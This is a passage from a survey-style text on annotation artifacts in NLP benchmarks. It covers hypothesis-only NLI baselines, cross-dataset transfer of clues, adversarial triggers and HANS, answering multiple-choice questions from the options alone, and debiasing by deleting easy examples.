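How much each person writes seems to matter. Malaviya and colleagues asked their workers to write no more than 32 questions each. They report confirming Geva's result, but in six of seven comparisons, their models' accuracy on a random set of unfamiliar workers was within a point of their accuracy on an ordinary random split. Accuracy dropped more clearly when the training questions came from the third of workers who relied most on a shortcut. It was then 0.6 to 3.5 points lower than with randomly chosen workers on six of the seven measures. With no dominant writer to recognize, the remaining effect came mostly from habits that many workers had to some degree.

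People who rate existing text also have individual habits. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a language model, to predict how particular people had rated texts for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. They gave the model the type of output layer that reward models use, and their data contained 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The model's predictions were much more accurate when it was given the rater's identifier as well as the text, but the identifier did not help with raters who were not in the training data.

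Information about a rater's age, gender, race and education helped less, and that gain also disappeared with new raters. The gain came mainly from raters with an unusual combination of attributes, whose descriptions effectively identified them. Raters' individual habits are thus regular enough for a model to learn, but the model needs to know whose rating it is predicting. It can't infer this from a text that someone else wrote, as it might infer which worker wrote an example from the wording.

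## Which artifacts carry over from one dataset to another

SNLI's writers all read the same instructions, worked from the same kind of photo caption and filled in the same three fields. A habit caused by those conditions would be limited to SNLI, but one that comes from how people usually write, or from what they know about the world, should appear in other datasets too. Likewise, new guidelines for raters might remove an error that the old guidelines caused, but they would do little about an error that most people make anyway.

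### Ten datasets built in three ways

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) trained hypothesis-only classifiers on ten NLI datasets. Two, SNLI and MultiNLI, are elicited, meaning that crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. In five others, people only labeled the sentence pairs. SciTail's hypotheses, for example, are statements made from science questions and their answers. Software paired them with sentences from science texts, and crowdworkers decided whether each sentence entailed its paired statement. The remaining three are recast datasets, which software converted from data collected for other tasks. One of these, DPR, replaces a pronoun with a noun it might refer to, so that "People raise dogs because they are obedient" entails "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient".

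The table compares the classifier's accuracy with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. The MultiNLI figures come from its validation data, and the rest come from test data.

| Dataset | Type | Pairs (approx.) | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
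| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier beat always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, with the largest relative gains on the elicited ones. Its accuracy was twice the baseline on SNLI and 57% higher on MultiNLI, compared with at most 32% higher elsewhere. This is what one would expect if writing sentences to fit a label produces clues, but Poliak and colleagues caution that they see no general trend by method of construction. The most common label was already right more often in the judged and recast datasets, which left less to gain. In percentage points, the gain on SPR was 21, slightly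 more than on MultiNLI.

The four datasets without any gain are also the four smallest, and in each one the classifier gave every pair the same answer. It may need more than 10,000 examples to find weak clues, so the lack of a gain doesn't prove that a dataset has no clues.

Poliak and colleagues also examined where some of the gains came from. SPR's hypotheses follow templates that assign a property to someone or something in the premise, and the classifier beat the best published result for the dataset, 80.6%. It correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", but failed on subjects like "Each side", which give no clue to the answer. They distinguish this from writing habits because the classifier is using a regularity of the real world, though one that makes the premise unnecessary.

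In FN+, software replaced one word of each sentence with a possible paraphrase, sometimes producing nonsense like "That is the way the system creations". In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled as not entailed. Broken grammar was therefore a clue to the label. This clue came from the conversion method, since no worker had been asked to write a sentence for a given label.

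### Testing one dataset's clues on another

The survey found clues in many datasets, but they may not be the same clues. Testing whether they are the same requires training a classifier on one dataset and using it to predict labels in another. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) did this in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, using a simple neural network given only the hypotheses.

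Zhang and colleagues measured the classifier's performance with AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For contradiction, AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen contradiction a higher contradiction score than a randomly chosen pair with another label. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the classifier ranks pairs in the wrong order more often than the right one. They averaged AUC over the three labels and five training runs. AUC suits this comparison because it doesn't depend on how common each label is, which differs between the datasets.

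| Trained on hypotheses from | SNLI | MultiNLI | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.850 | 0.631–0.640 | 0.625 | 0.508 |
| MultiNLI | 0.648 | 0.725 | 0.608 | 0.459 |

Of the two figures for SNLI's clues on MultiNLI, one is for familiar genres and the other is for unfamiliar genres. Both classifiers did better than guessing on the other elicited dataset, so the two datasets share some clues.

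Comparing each cross-dataset score with that of a classifier trained on the tested dataset gives a rough estimate of how much carries over. On SNLI, the SNLI-trained classifier scored 0.35 above chance and the MultiNLI-trained one 0.15, or a little over 40% as much. On MultiNLI, the SNLI-trained classifier scored about 60% as far above chance as the MultiNLI-trained one. AUC doesn't divide neatly into parts, so these percentages are only indicative, but they suggest that about half of the signal is common to both datasets and the rest is specific to one. "Cat" is probably a clue specific to SNLI, because it easily contradicts a caption about a dog but is rarely useful for a government report. Some of the common signal may also come from the instructions, since MultiNLI's workers wrote to the same three labels under a procedure copied from SNLI.

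SICK is a harder test, because rules generated its sentences and people only judged the pairs. Zhang and colleagues hadn't expected clues from SNLI and MultiNLI to work there, yet both classifiers scored above 0.6. Poliak and colleagues' classifier, trained on SICK itself, had found no clues. The two results are compatible, since a classifier can rank pairs better than chance and still always predict the most common label. Zhang and colleagues don't trace their result to particular words, but negation is a plausible candidate, because almost any method of producing contradictions will use it.

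Zhang and colleagues tested the part of JOCI whose premises are photo captions from SNLI's training data. Software drawing on general knowledge generated the hypotheses, and people rated how likely each one was. SNLI's clues were useless there, at 0.508, even though the captions were the same, which ties the clues to the people who wrote SNLI's hypotheses rather than to the photos. MultiNLI's clues were slightly misleading, at 0.459. A model that relies on them would do worse on JOCI than one that ignores them, and in the researchers' tests a MultiNLI-trained model that read both sentences got only 41% of JOCI's labels right. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether such patterns are defects of the datasets or "some kind of nature".

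More recent dataset builders have used similar checks to vouch for their data, not always convincingly. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested its new dataset with models trained on hypotheses from an older collection of scientific sentence pairs. These models did much worse than models that saw both sentences, and the paper concludes that the dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts. But a classifier trained on another dataset can only use clues that the two datasets share, so it would miss any that are peculiar to the new one. A classifier trained on JOCI, for example, would miss most of the clues in SNLI. Scoring well below a full-input model doesn't prove that a dataset is free of artifacts either. Poliak and colleagues' classifier was 20 points below the best full model on SNLI, which is full of artifacts.

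*SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture, reports that two Gemma models got F1 scores of 21% to 29% from the hypothesis alone, and 77% to 88% with the premise. The paper treats scores below the 33.3% expected from guessing as a sign that the dataset is robust. But if F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" scores only 17%. "Neutral" is a sensible answer when the premise is missing, so the low scores may mainly reflect how the models respond to incomplete questions.

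### Language models given the same instructions

The hypotheses that Proebsting and Poliak collected from GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B also allow a comparison between writers who were given nearly the same instructions and captions. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports BERT's accuracy for every combination of training and test writers.

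| Trained on hypotheses by | SNLI workers | Llama 2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

All of these accuracies are well above the 33% expected from guessing, so the crowd's text and the three models' text share some clues. The 88% in the first row suggests that GPT-4 used many of the crowd's devices with less variety, so a clue found in a tenth of human contradictions may appear in most of GPT-4's. Transfer was weaker in the other direction. A classifier trained on GPT-4's text reached 65% on SNLI, and one trained on Mistral's text reached only 51%, because a single model's repetitive text contains only some of the crowd's clues.

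SNLI-trained classifiers averaged 74% on the three models' text (first row), the same as classifiers trained on one model averaged on the other two. The models' hypotheses therefore appear no more similar to one another than to the crowd's, at least when judged by BERT classifiers. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models may have similar biases, because classifiers trained on one model's text do much better on another model's than on SNLI. But the scores in SNLI's column are low mostly because human hypotheses are harder to label whatever the classifier was trained on, including SNLI itself.

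Classifiers trained on other writers had more trouble labeling Mistral's hypotheses than those of the other two models, perhaps partly because Mistral's hypotheses often didn't fit the label they were written for. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 premise-hypothesis pairs per writer and agreed with 84% of Mistral's labels, compared with 94% of GPT-4's and 93% of SNLI's. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

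Some clues in the word lists are shared across models or with human-written data, while others are specific to one model. "Outdoors" is strongly associated with entailment for all three models, and "cat" with contradiction for Llama 2 and GPT-4, as it is in human-written hypotheses. "Practicing" is associated with neutral for the same two models, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists "practicing for" among the strong clues to that label in SNLI. But only Llama 2 often wrote about celebrities and autographs, and only Mistral often had people "sit on a bench", a phrase that occurs more than 10,000 times in its hypotheses.

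### Why different writers leave the same clues

Shared instructions explain some of this. The example caption that SNLI's workers saw begins with "There", and so do many of the models' entailed hypotheses. In Mistral's text, 99% of the 16,707 uses of capitalized "There" are in entailments, but in SNLI the word isn't concentrated enough to make the list of strong clues. Mistral also copied "couch" from the example contradiction, and Llama 2 copied "Someone" from the example neutral caption. The models seem to have followed the wording more literally than the workers did. But Proebsting and Poliak used only one prompt, so they can't say how much a different example would change the results.

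Question-answering datasets offer the variation in instructions that SNLI lacks, and annotators' habits differ from one dataset to the next. Parmar and colleagues class both DuoRC and Ropes as reading comprehension, but 85% of DuoRC's training questions begin with "how", "what" or "who" and an auxiliary verb, while 74% of Ropes's contain "which" and an auxiliary verb. Each pattern also dominates the examples in that dataset's instructions. The Ropes pattern falls to 21% of the test questions, so the habit didn't hold even within one dataset. Parmar and colleagues also compare QASC and HotpotQA, whose questions both require combining several facts. They say the "What is" of 48% of QASC's questions is entirely different from HotpotQA's dominant pattern, but the HotpotQA pattern they print allows "what" followed by a verb such as "is", so it would match "What is" too.

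These are habits of phrasing rather than clues to answers, but wrong answers can also be specific to one dataset. *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering* (2018) trained a classifier to tell which of two datasets of questions about images an example came from. The datasets remained distinguishable after the researchers removed the yes-or-no questions from one of them. They attribute this to the wrong answers, which the two teams had created in very different ways. Writers can use almost anything as a wrong answer, so how they choose matters a great deal.

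Shared training data may also make language models agree. Proebsting and Poliak hoped to check whether SNLI was in the training data by using models whose data is public, but those models couldn't write accurate entailments. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) provides some evidence from several models that wrote wrong answers for existing multiple-choice questions. Their answers resembled one another's but were generally unlike the human ones. The Qwen models, which probably learned from the same data, were the most alike. All the models received the same short prompt, which may explain some of the resemblance but can't easily explain why the Qwen models were closest. The study only tested writing, but if related models also share habits when they grade answers, replacing one judge model with a relative would vary the errors less than hiring a different crowd would.

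Artifacts can also come from common knowledge. Sleeping became a stock contradiction in SNLI, although the example in the instructions doesn't mention it. Poliak and colleagues note that it is normal for people to give the same answers when researchers ask them to produce material of this kind. In studies where people list the features of familiar things, for example, many list the same ones.

Word overlap between a question and its passage is a similar clue that carries over. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, trained BERT on five question-answering datasets and tested each model on all five. On every test set, the model trained on that dataset did best, by 12 to 25 points of F1, so most of what the models learned was specific to one dataset, including its type of text and usual length of answer. But the more of a question's words appeared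 in the passage, the more of the five models answered it correctly, and the fewer recognized when it had no answer. Crowdworkers' instructions can't be the whole explanation, because one of the datasets consists of questions that people had typed into Google, and a passage that answers a question naturally repeats some of its words.

World knowledge makes it harder to say what counts as an artifact. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) describe a multiple-choice question with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only these options could pick the can because it is the only drink, or it could infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that. Balepur and colleagues treat only the first strategy as a shortcut. To tell the two apart, they ask three language models to answer from the options and reconstruct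 the question, and another model checks whether the reconstruction matches the original. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) likewise argues that accuracy from the options alone can't show whether a dataset is flawed.

Someone who knows a subject can sometimes reject a wrong answer without reading the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, removed the questions from 11,990 items written for a Ukrainian judges' exam and asked models to choose among the four answer options alone. In one item, about what a child under 14 may do alone, the right answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions". A wrong option replaces "minor" with "various", which isn't the wording of the law, so someone who knows the law can rule it out.

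Only strong models could exploit this much. After correcting for each model's preference for certain answer positions, Ovcharov found that GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24 points above. Fourteen of the eighteen models scored within about three points of 25%. When the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess were removed, Haiku scored only 20% on the remaining 8,128, but GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right. On the items that Haiku had guessed, eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79%. Evidently the models responded to some of the same clues, and the better ones found more.

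On LEXam, another collection of law exam questions, the same test gave results at chance level. Its options are phrases such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing without it.

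## What models learn from artifacts

A hypothesis-only classifier can use only clues in the hypothesis. A model that also reads the premise could ignore those clues and compare the two sentences, so the existence of artifacts doesn't prove that such a model uses them.

### Easy and hard pairs

To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split each NLI test set into easy pairs, which their classifier had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard pairs, which it had not. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time, neural networks published between 2016 and 2018, on both sentences of every training pair and scored each model on the two groups. The MultiNLI figures below are for the genres that appear in the training data.

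| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

DIIN, the strongest of the three, labeled 86.5% of all SNLI test pairs correctly. It mislabeled about one in 15 easy pairs, but more than one in four hard pairs.

The split between easy and hard pairs is weaker evidence than it looks for Gururangan and colleagues' conclusion that these models rely heavily on artifacts and owe most of their success to the easy pairs. Easy pairs make up about 72% of DIIN's correct answers, only slightly more than their 67% share of SNLI's test set. A model that used only the classifier's clues would score close to zero on the hard pairs, since the classifier got all of them wrong. DIIN scored 72.7% on them, so it also used the premise.

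Hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. A pair that is ambiguous or has the wrong label will often end up in the hard group, because the hypothesis gives little indication of the recorded label. A stock contradiction such as "The man is sleeping" is also easy to recognize for anyone who can see the premise. So a model that had learned no clues might still do better on the easy pairs. A more convincing test would change the clue and leave the rest of the pair unchanged.

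### Adding one word

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) ran a test of this kind using universal triggers, short strings that push a model towards a chosen answer when added to any input. For SNLI, the trigger was a single word at the start of the hypothesis. The search started with "the" and chose better candidates over many batches of pairs, using the gradient to estimate how replacing the word would change the model's loss.

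Wallace and colleagues searched with two models, ESIM and DAM, and left out a third, a version of DAM that uses ELMo word representations. The table gives accuracy on entailed pairs.

| Word added | ESIM | DAM | DAM with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| sad | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| championship | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.8% |

DAM labeled 99.4% of the entailed pairs as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front. "Nobody" is also the word with the highest PMI for contradiction in SNLI, and most of the other triggers rank high for the label they produce. Wallace and colleagues then chose triggers only for their high PMI with contradiction. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut DAM's accuracy on entailed pairs to between 1% and 4%.

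The words "tv" and "championship" don't deny anything, so a model that mainly compared the two sentences would have little reason to change its answer because of them. "Nobody" is a less clear case, because someone might read it at the start of a sentence as a denial, which would make contradiction a defensible answer. The third model's accuracy fell just as far even though the search never used that model, so the weakness probably comes from the training data that all three shared.

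Contradictions were harder to flip. The best triggers lowered accuracy on them by an average of 8 points for ESIM and 18 to 19 points for the other two. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models lean towards entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. A fixed trigger word can't exploit this tendency because it can't make every hypothesis more similar to its premise.

### Repeating the premise

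McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) had tested for that preference a few months earlier in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. They defined three rules that a model might use to decide that a premise entails a hypothesis. Under the overlap rule, a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". Under the subsequence rule, it entails any unbroken stretch of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" entails "The actor danced". Under the constituent rule, it entails any complete grammatical unit within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept".

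HANS is a test set for detecting these rules. It has 1,000 examples from each of 30 sentence templates. The rules give the right answer in half of the templates and the wrong answer in the other half, so a model that follows them will score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second.

All four models they tested, including BERT, came close to this. The models had trained on MultiNLI and did well on its test set. On HANS they were almost always right when the answer was entailment, but when it was not, most scores were below 10%, and guessing would have given 50%. BERT labeled 84% of MultiNLI's test pairs correctly but mislabeled every HANS pair that swaps subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Mechanical Turk workers found the sentences difficult, averaging 76% on a sample of HANS, but they scored about the same on the entailed pairs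 (75%) as on the others (77%), so they weren't following the rules.

A hypothesis-only classifier can't use word overlap as a clue, because its input doesn't include the premise. DIIN's success on the hard pairs therefore doesn't prove that it had learned to infer. It used the premise, but it may have done so partly by counting the words the premise shared with the hypothesis.

### Shortcuts in reading comprehension

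The same problem appears in question answering, where a test that hides part of the input can miss shortcuts that use all of it. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) randomized either the questions or the passages in five datasets, so that a model had to learn from the other part. A model without usable questions scored at least 50% on 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, which uses simple template-generated stories. On the Children's Book Test, where the model fills in a word missing from a story, one model found the missing verb 55.7% of the time without the passage and 52.5% with it.

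Who-did-What removes a person's name from a news story and offers 3.5 candidate names on average. A model reached 52.2% accuracy without the question and 67.0% with it. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model had memorized facts about the people named.

Programs generated these three datasets, so crowd workers' habits can't be the explanation. Kaushik and Lipton speculate that such datasets are especially prone to hidden weaknesses because their makers can publish them without spending much time reading the examples. SQuAD, whose questions crowd workers wrote, was much harder to answer from partial input. A strong model's F1 score fell from 79.1 to 4.0 without the passage and to 14.8 without the question. Kaushik and Lipton describe SQuAD as unusually carefully designed.

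Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, exposed a shortcut in SQuAD models that depends on both the question and the passage. They added a sentence to the end of each passage that resembled the question but didn't answer it. To create this sentence, a program replaced names, numbers and some other words in the question, made up an answer of the same type as the real one, and combined the two into a statement. Crowd workers then corrected the grammar.

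When asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model correctly answered John Elway. The researchers then added a sentence to the passage saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

Across 16 published models, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4 with the most damaging of up to five added sentences for each model and question, and to 46.6 with one sentence chosen at random. Crowd workers' score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 with the random sentence. Jia and Liang examined the new errors of four models, and in 96.6% of them the wrong answer came from the added sentence.

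The models seem to have looked for a phrase of the right type near words from the question. Wallace and colleagues found more evidence of this when they built triggers for SQuAD. One trigger was a string of words around "new york" that made a model give that answer to "where" questions. On the model they were built for, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" questions worked a little under half the time with the full questions, and every time when the researchers cut each question down to its question word.

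The dataset's contribution to this effect is less clear than in NLI. Some trigger words, such as "because" for "why" questions, often appear next to the answers in SQuAD. But triggers made only from such words worked barely better than inserting the wrong answer alone, so word statistics explain only part of the effect.

### Why shortcuts come first and stay

Shortcuts are attractive to a learner when they are simple, apply often and are rarely wrong. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a classifier that keeps one weight for each pair of word and label and adds up the weights of the words it sees. Suppose training starts with every weight at zero, so that each of the three labels gets a probability of one third. The first update to the weight linking a word to a label is then proportional to

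f · (s − 1/3)

where f is the fraction of examples that contain the word and s is the share of those examples that have the label. In the SNLI counts given earlier, "sleeping" appears in 1.3% of the pairs, and 84% of its uses are in contradictions, which gives 0.0066. "Nobody" is a more reliable clue, at 93%, but it appears in only 0.44% of the pairs, which gives 0.0026. The weight for "sleeping" therefore grows about two and a half times as fast at first.

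Comparing two sentences is much harder to learn because no single weight does it. A network has to represent what each sentence means and then how the two relate, and the comparison doesn't reduce the loss much until the network has made some progress on both. This is a reason to expect models to learn the word clues first, but it is an inference, since none of the experiments above tracked the models during training.

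McCoy and colleagues provide better evidence on why a model keeps a shortcut. They counted how often their three rules (overlap, subsequence and constituent) are right and wrong in MultiNLI's training data. The overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts.

| Rule | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
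| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Only 261 of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, less than 0.07%, are exceptions to the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those by adding a rule about negation, so only the other 128 would train it to track who did what to whom. Learning to do so would barely change the average loss.

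The design of the model also matters. SPINN, a model that receives each sentence's grammatical structure, did better on some of the HANS examples than two other models trained on the same data. Still, McCoy and colleagues attribute most of the failure to the data. BERT does well on tests that require telling subjects from objects, so it probably had the information needed to detect when the two were swapped, but training on MultiNLI did little to make it use that information.

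They checked this by adding 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the original training set and including none of the test examples. BERT then did very well on HANS, but its accuracy on MultiNLI's own test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the improvement on HANS.

The training data added to correct the shortcut partly taught BERT another one. When McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added data, BERT handled some of the missing types correctly but got 0% on passive sentences that entail their hypothesis. The passives that remained in the added data were all examples of non-entailment, so BERT may have learned that passives never entail.

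Jia and Liang trained a SQuAD model on passages that ended with a misleading sentence, and its score on such passages rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the sentence to the start of the passage and used a different set of made-up answers, the model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the particular wrong answers it had seen.

### Language models that never see the question

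These results come from older models, tiny by current standards, that were trained or fine-tuned on the dataset in question. A large language model learns from a huge amount of general text and can answer benchmark questions after seeing only a few examples or none, so it has little chance to learn one dataset's clues from that dataset's labels, unless the test questions were in its training text.

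Language models can often pick the right option without seeing the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks, along with 5 to 25 solved examples. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The highest accuracy was 58.5%, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the best continuation of a text. HellaSwag was also the only one of the three benchmarks for which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have given the answers away.

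Balepur and colleagues tested several other explanations. To check for memorization, they replaced all four options with the right answer, so only a model that remembered the correct letter could do better than guessing. This and two similar tests showed no strong sign of memorization. On two of the benchmarks, the models did worse when they judged each option separately than when they saw all four, so they must have been comparing the options.

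The models could also sometimes infer the original question from its answer options. When Llama 2 made up a question for a set of science answer options and then answered it correctly, its question had the same meaning as the original in 42% of 43 usable cases.

A model that does well without the question may still use the question when it has one. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions in which the right answer to each was also a wrong option for the other. They then gave both questions the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain". A model that looked only at the options would get exactly one question in each pair right, for an accuracy of 50%.

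Balepur and Rudinger ranked 12 models by accuracy on the resulting 820 questions and on the original datasets. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a Kendall's τ of 0.88 or 0.91 depending on the number of solved examples in the prompt (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). They conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to the options. That is a fair conclusion about ranks, but the order would also stay the same if all 12 models used the options to a similar degree. Comparing the accuracies can't show whether they did, because the new questions have two options and the originals have up to eight.

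*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* extended the test in 2025 to 12 newer models that can write out their reasoning before answering. All did well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark with the question present, but in only 15 without it. More reasoning effort made the written reasoning longer but hardly improved accuracy without the question.

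The written reasoning gives some idea of how the models chose their answers. The paper classifies the strategies used in 180 examples from ARC. Some were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others were to recall facts, rule out false options or try to guess the question. The model's guesses at the question matched the original 83% of the time when it then chose the right answer, and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Shallow cues were associated with wrong answers on ARC, but not on MMLU, a set of college-level questions.

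A model's written reasoning may not show what produced its answer. The paper treats it as "soft evidence", after checks which found, among other things, that GPT-5 could usually tell from the reasoning alone which option a model would choose.

In one example, a model relied on a shallow cue that disappeared when a single option was changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question, which was about demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat. It chose the engine, the correct answer, because that was the only option not found in a kitchen. When a gas stove replaced the engine, the model chose the glass bottle.

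Ovcharov's results for GPT-5.6 indicate that clues in the answer options still help the newest models, but a model that infers the question from them is doing something quite different from a classifier that checks for the word "nobody".

### Words, styles, writers and labelers

A model trained on labeled examples might learn a rule about particular words, a style rule that works across datasets, a model of the individual writer, or a model of what labelers in general do. Any of these would raise its score on a dataset with artifacts, but they would lead to different behavior elsewhere.

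The evidence for word rules is strong. When Wallace and colleagues added only one well-chosen word to the start of an entailed hypothesis, the models almost always switched from the right answer to a wrong one, though this worked far less often on contradictions. The overlap rule is more complicated because it involves both sentences, but it is equally mechanical.

The evidence is mixed on whether style rules transfer between datasets. Zhang and colleagues found that hypothesis-only classifiers kept part of their accuracy when moved between SNLI and MultiNLI but lost it on JOCI. Language models choose well among options from datasets they were not specifically trained on, which a rule about one dataset's vocabulary can't explain. But it is hard to tell in those experiments how much of their success comes from a sense of how right answers tend to sound and how much from knowledge of the subject.

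A model can also learn the habits of one prolific writer, as Geva and colleagues found, but those habits don't help it with examples by writers who weren't in its training data.

A general model of labelers would be more powerful than any of these. It would predict people's answers on an unfamiliar task, including their mistakes. To detect it, researchers would need questions on which most labelers make the same mistake but the model is able to find the right answer. A model that predicts labelers would give their wrong answer. None of the experiments in this section used such questions. The labels in these datasets are mostly correct, so a model that does the task and a model that predicts the labelers would usually give the same answer.

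The older models' failures are evidence that they had not learned to predict labelers. Few people would say that a sentence stops following from a caption when "championship" is added in front of it. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails, Mechanical Turk workers were right 77% of the time and most models less than 10% of the time. A model that had learned to predict labelers would have scored close to the workers. These models followed a pattern in the labelers' output, and kept following it where the labelers would have answered differently.

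Recent language models come closer, at least in what they write. In one test in the 2025 reasoning study, a model received the options "a proton", "a neutron", "an electron" and "an electron" without the question, along with instructions to use "any strategy necessary". In its reasoning, it noted that the repetition was probably an error but might also point to the intended answer. That is a guess about the person who wrote the question. When models could see the question, they mentioned shallow cues mostly after they had already found an answer, as a check on it.

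In a small experiment, the same study trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions in two ways, by supervised learning on the right answers and by reinforcement learning that rewarded reasoning that led to them. Both versions did better than chance without the question. Reinforcement learning had no large advantage there, but it helped more when the question was present. However, the reward depended on the right answer, so learning where people go wrong would not have increased it.

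## What happens when artifacts are removed

Researchers have tried to make the known shortcuts useless by deleting examples, reweighting them, and collecting new ones. A model that no longer gains from a shortcut might learn to compare the two sentences, or it might find another shortcut in the remaining examples.

### Deleting the easy examples

Suppose 100 hypotheses contain the word "no", of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailments. Deleting the 80 contradictions replaces one clue with another, because a model can then learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues warned of this problem and added that easy examples also teach real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggested balancing the clues across the labels instead of deleting examples.

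In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), He, Zha and Wang trained a simple classifier on features such as which words the two sentences share, whether "not" appears, and how much the sentences differ in length. They then deleted every MultiNLI training pair that this classifier labeled correctly and trained BERT on the rest. The table compares the result with ordinary training and with their own method, explained below. The last two columns give F1 scores for the HANS pairs that test the overlap rule. A model that gives every pair the same answer scores 66.7 for that answer and 0 for the other.

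| Training | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 84.5% | 67.2 | 7.8 |
| Easy pairs deleted | 51.7% | 10.0 | 66.0 |
| All pairs, alongside the simple classifier | 81.7% | 77.4 | 70.9 |

After ordinary training, BERT labeled almost every pair as entailed, and after deletion it labeled almost every pair as not entailed. It had apparently learned that high overlap signals non-entailment, since most of the remaining high-overlap pairs were not entailed. On SNLI, He and colleagues also deleted the pairs that a classifier based on each sentence's words got right. The ESIM model then scored 22.2%, below the chance level of about a third, so it had learned clues that led it to wrong answers.

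Deleting the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got right did less harm. BERT still reached 65.5% accuracy on MultiNLI, and its F1 score rose to 46.0 on the non-entailed HANS pairs and did not fall on the entailed ones.

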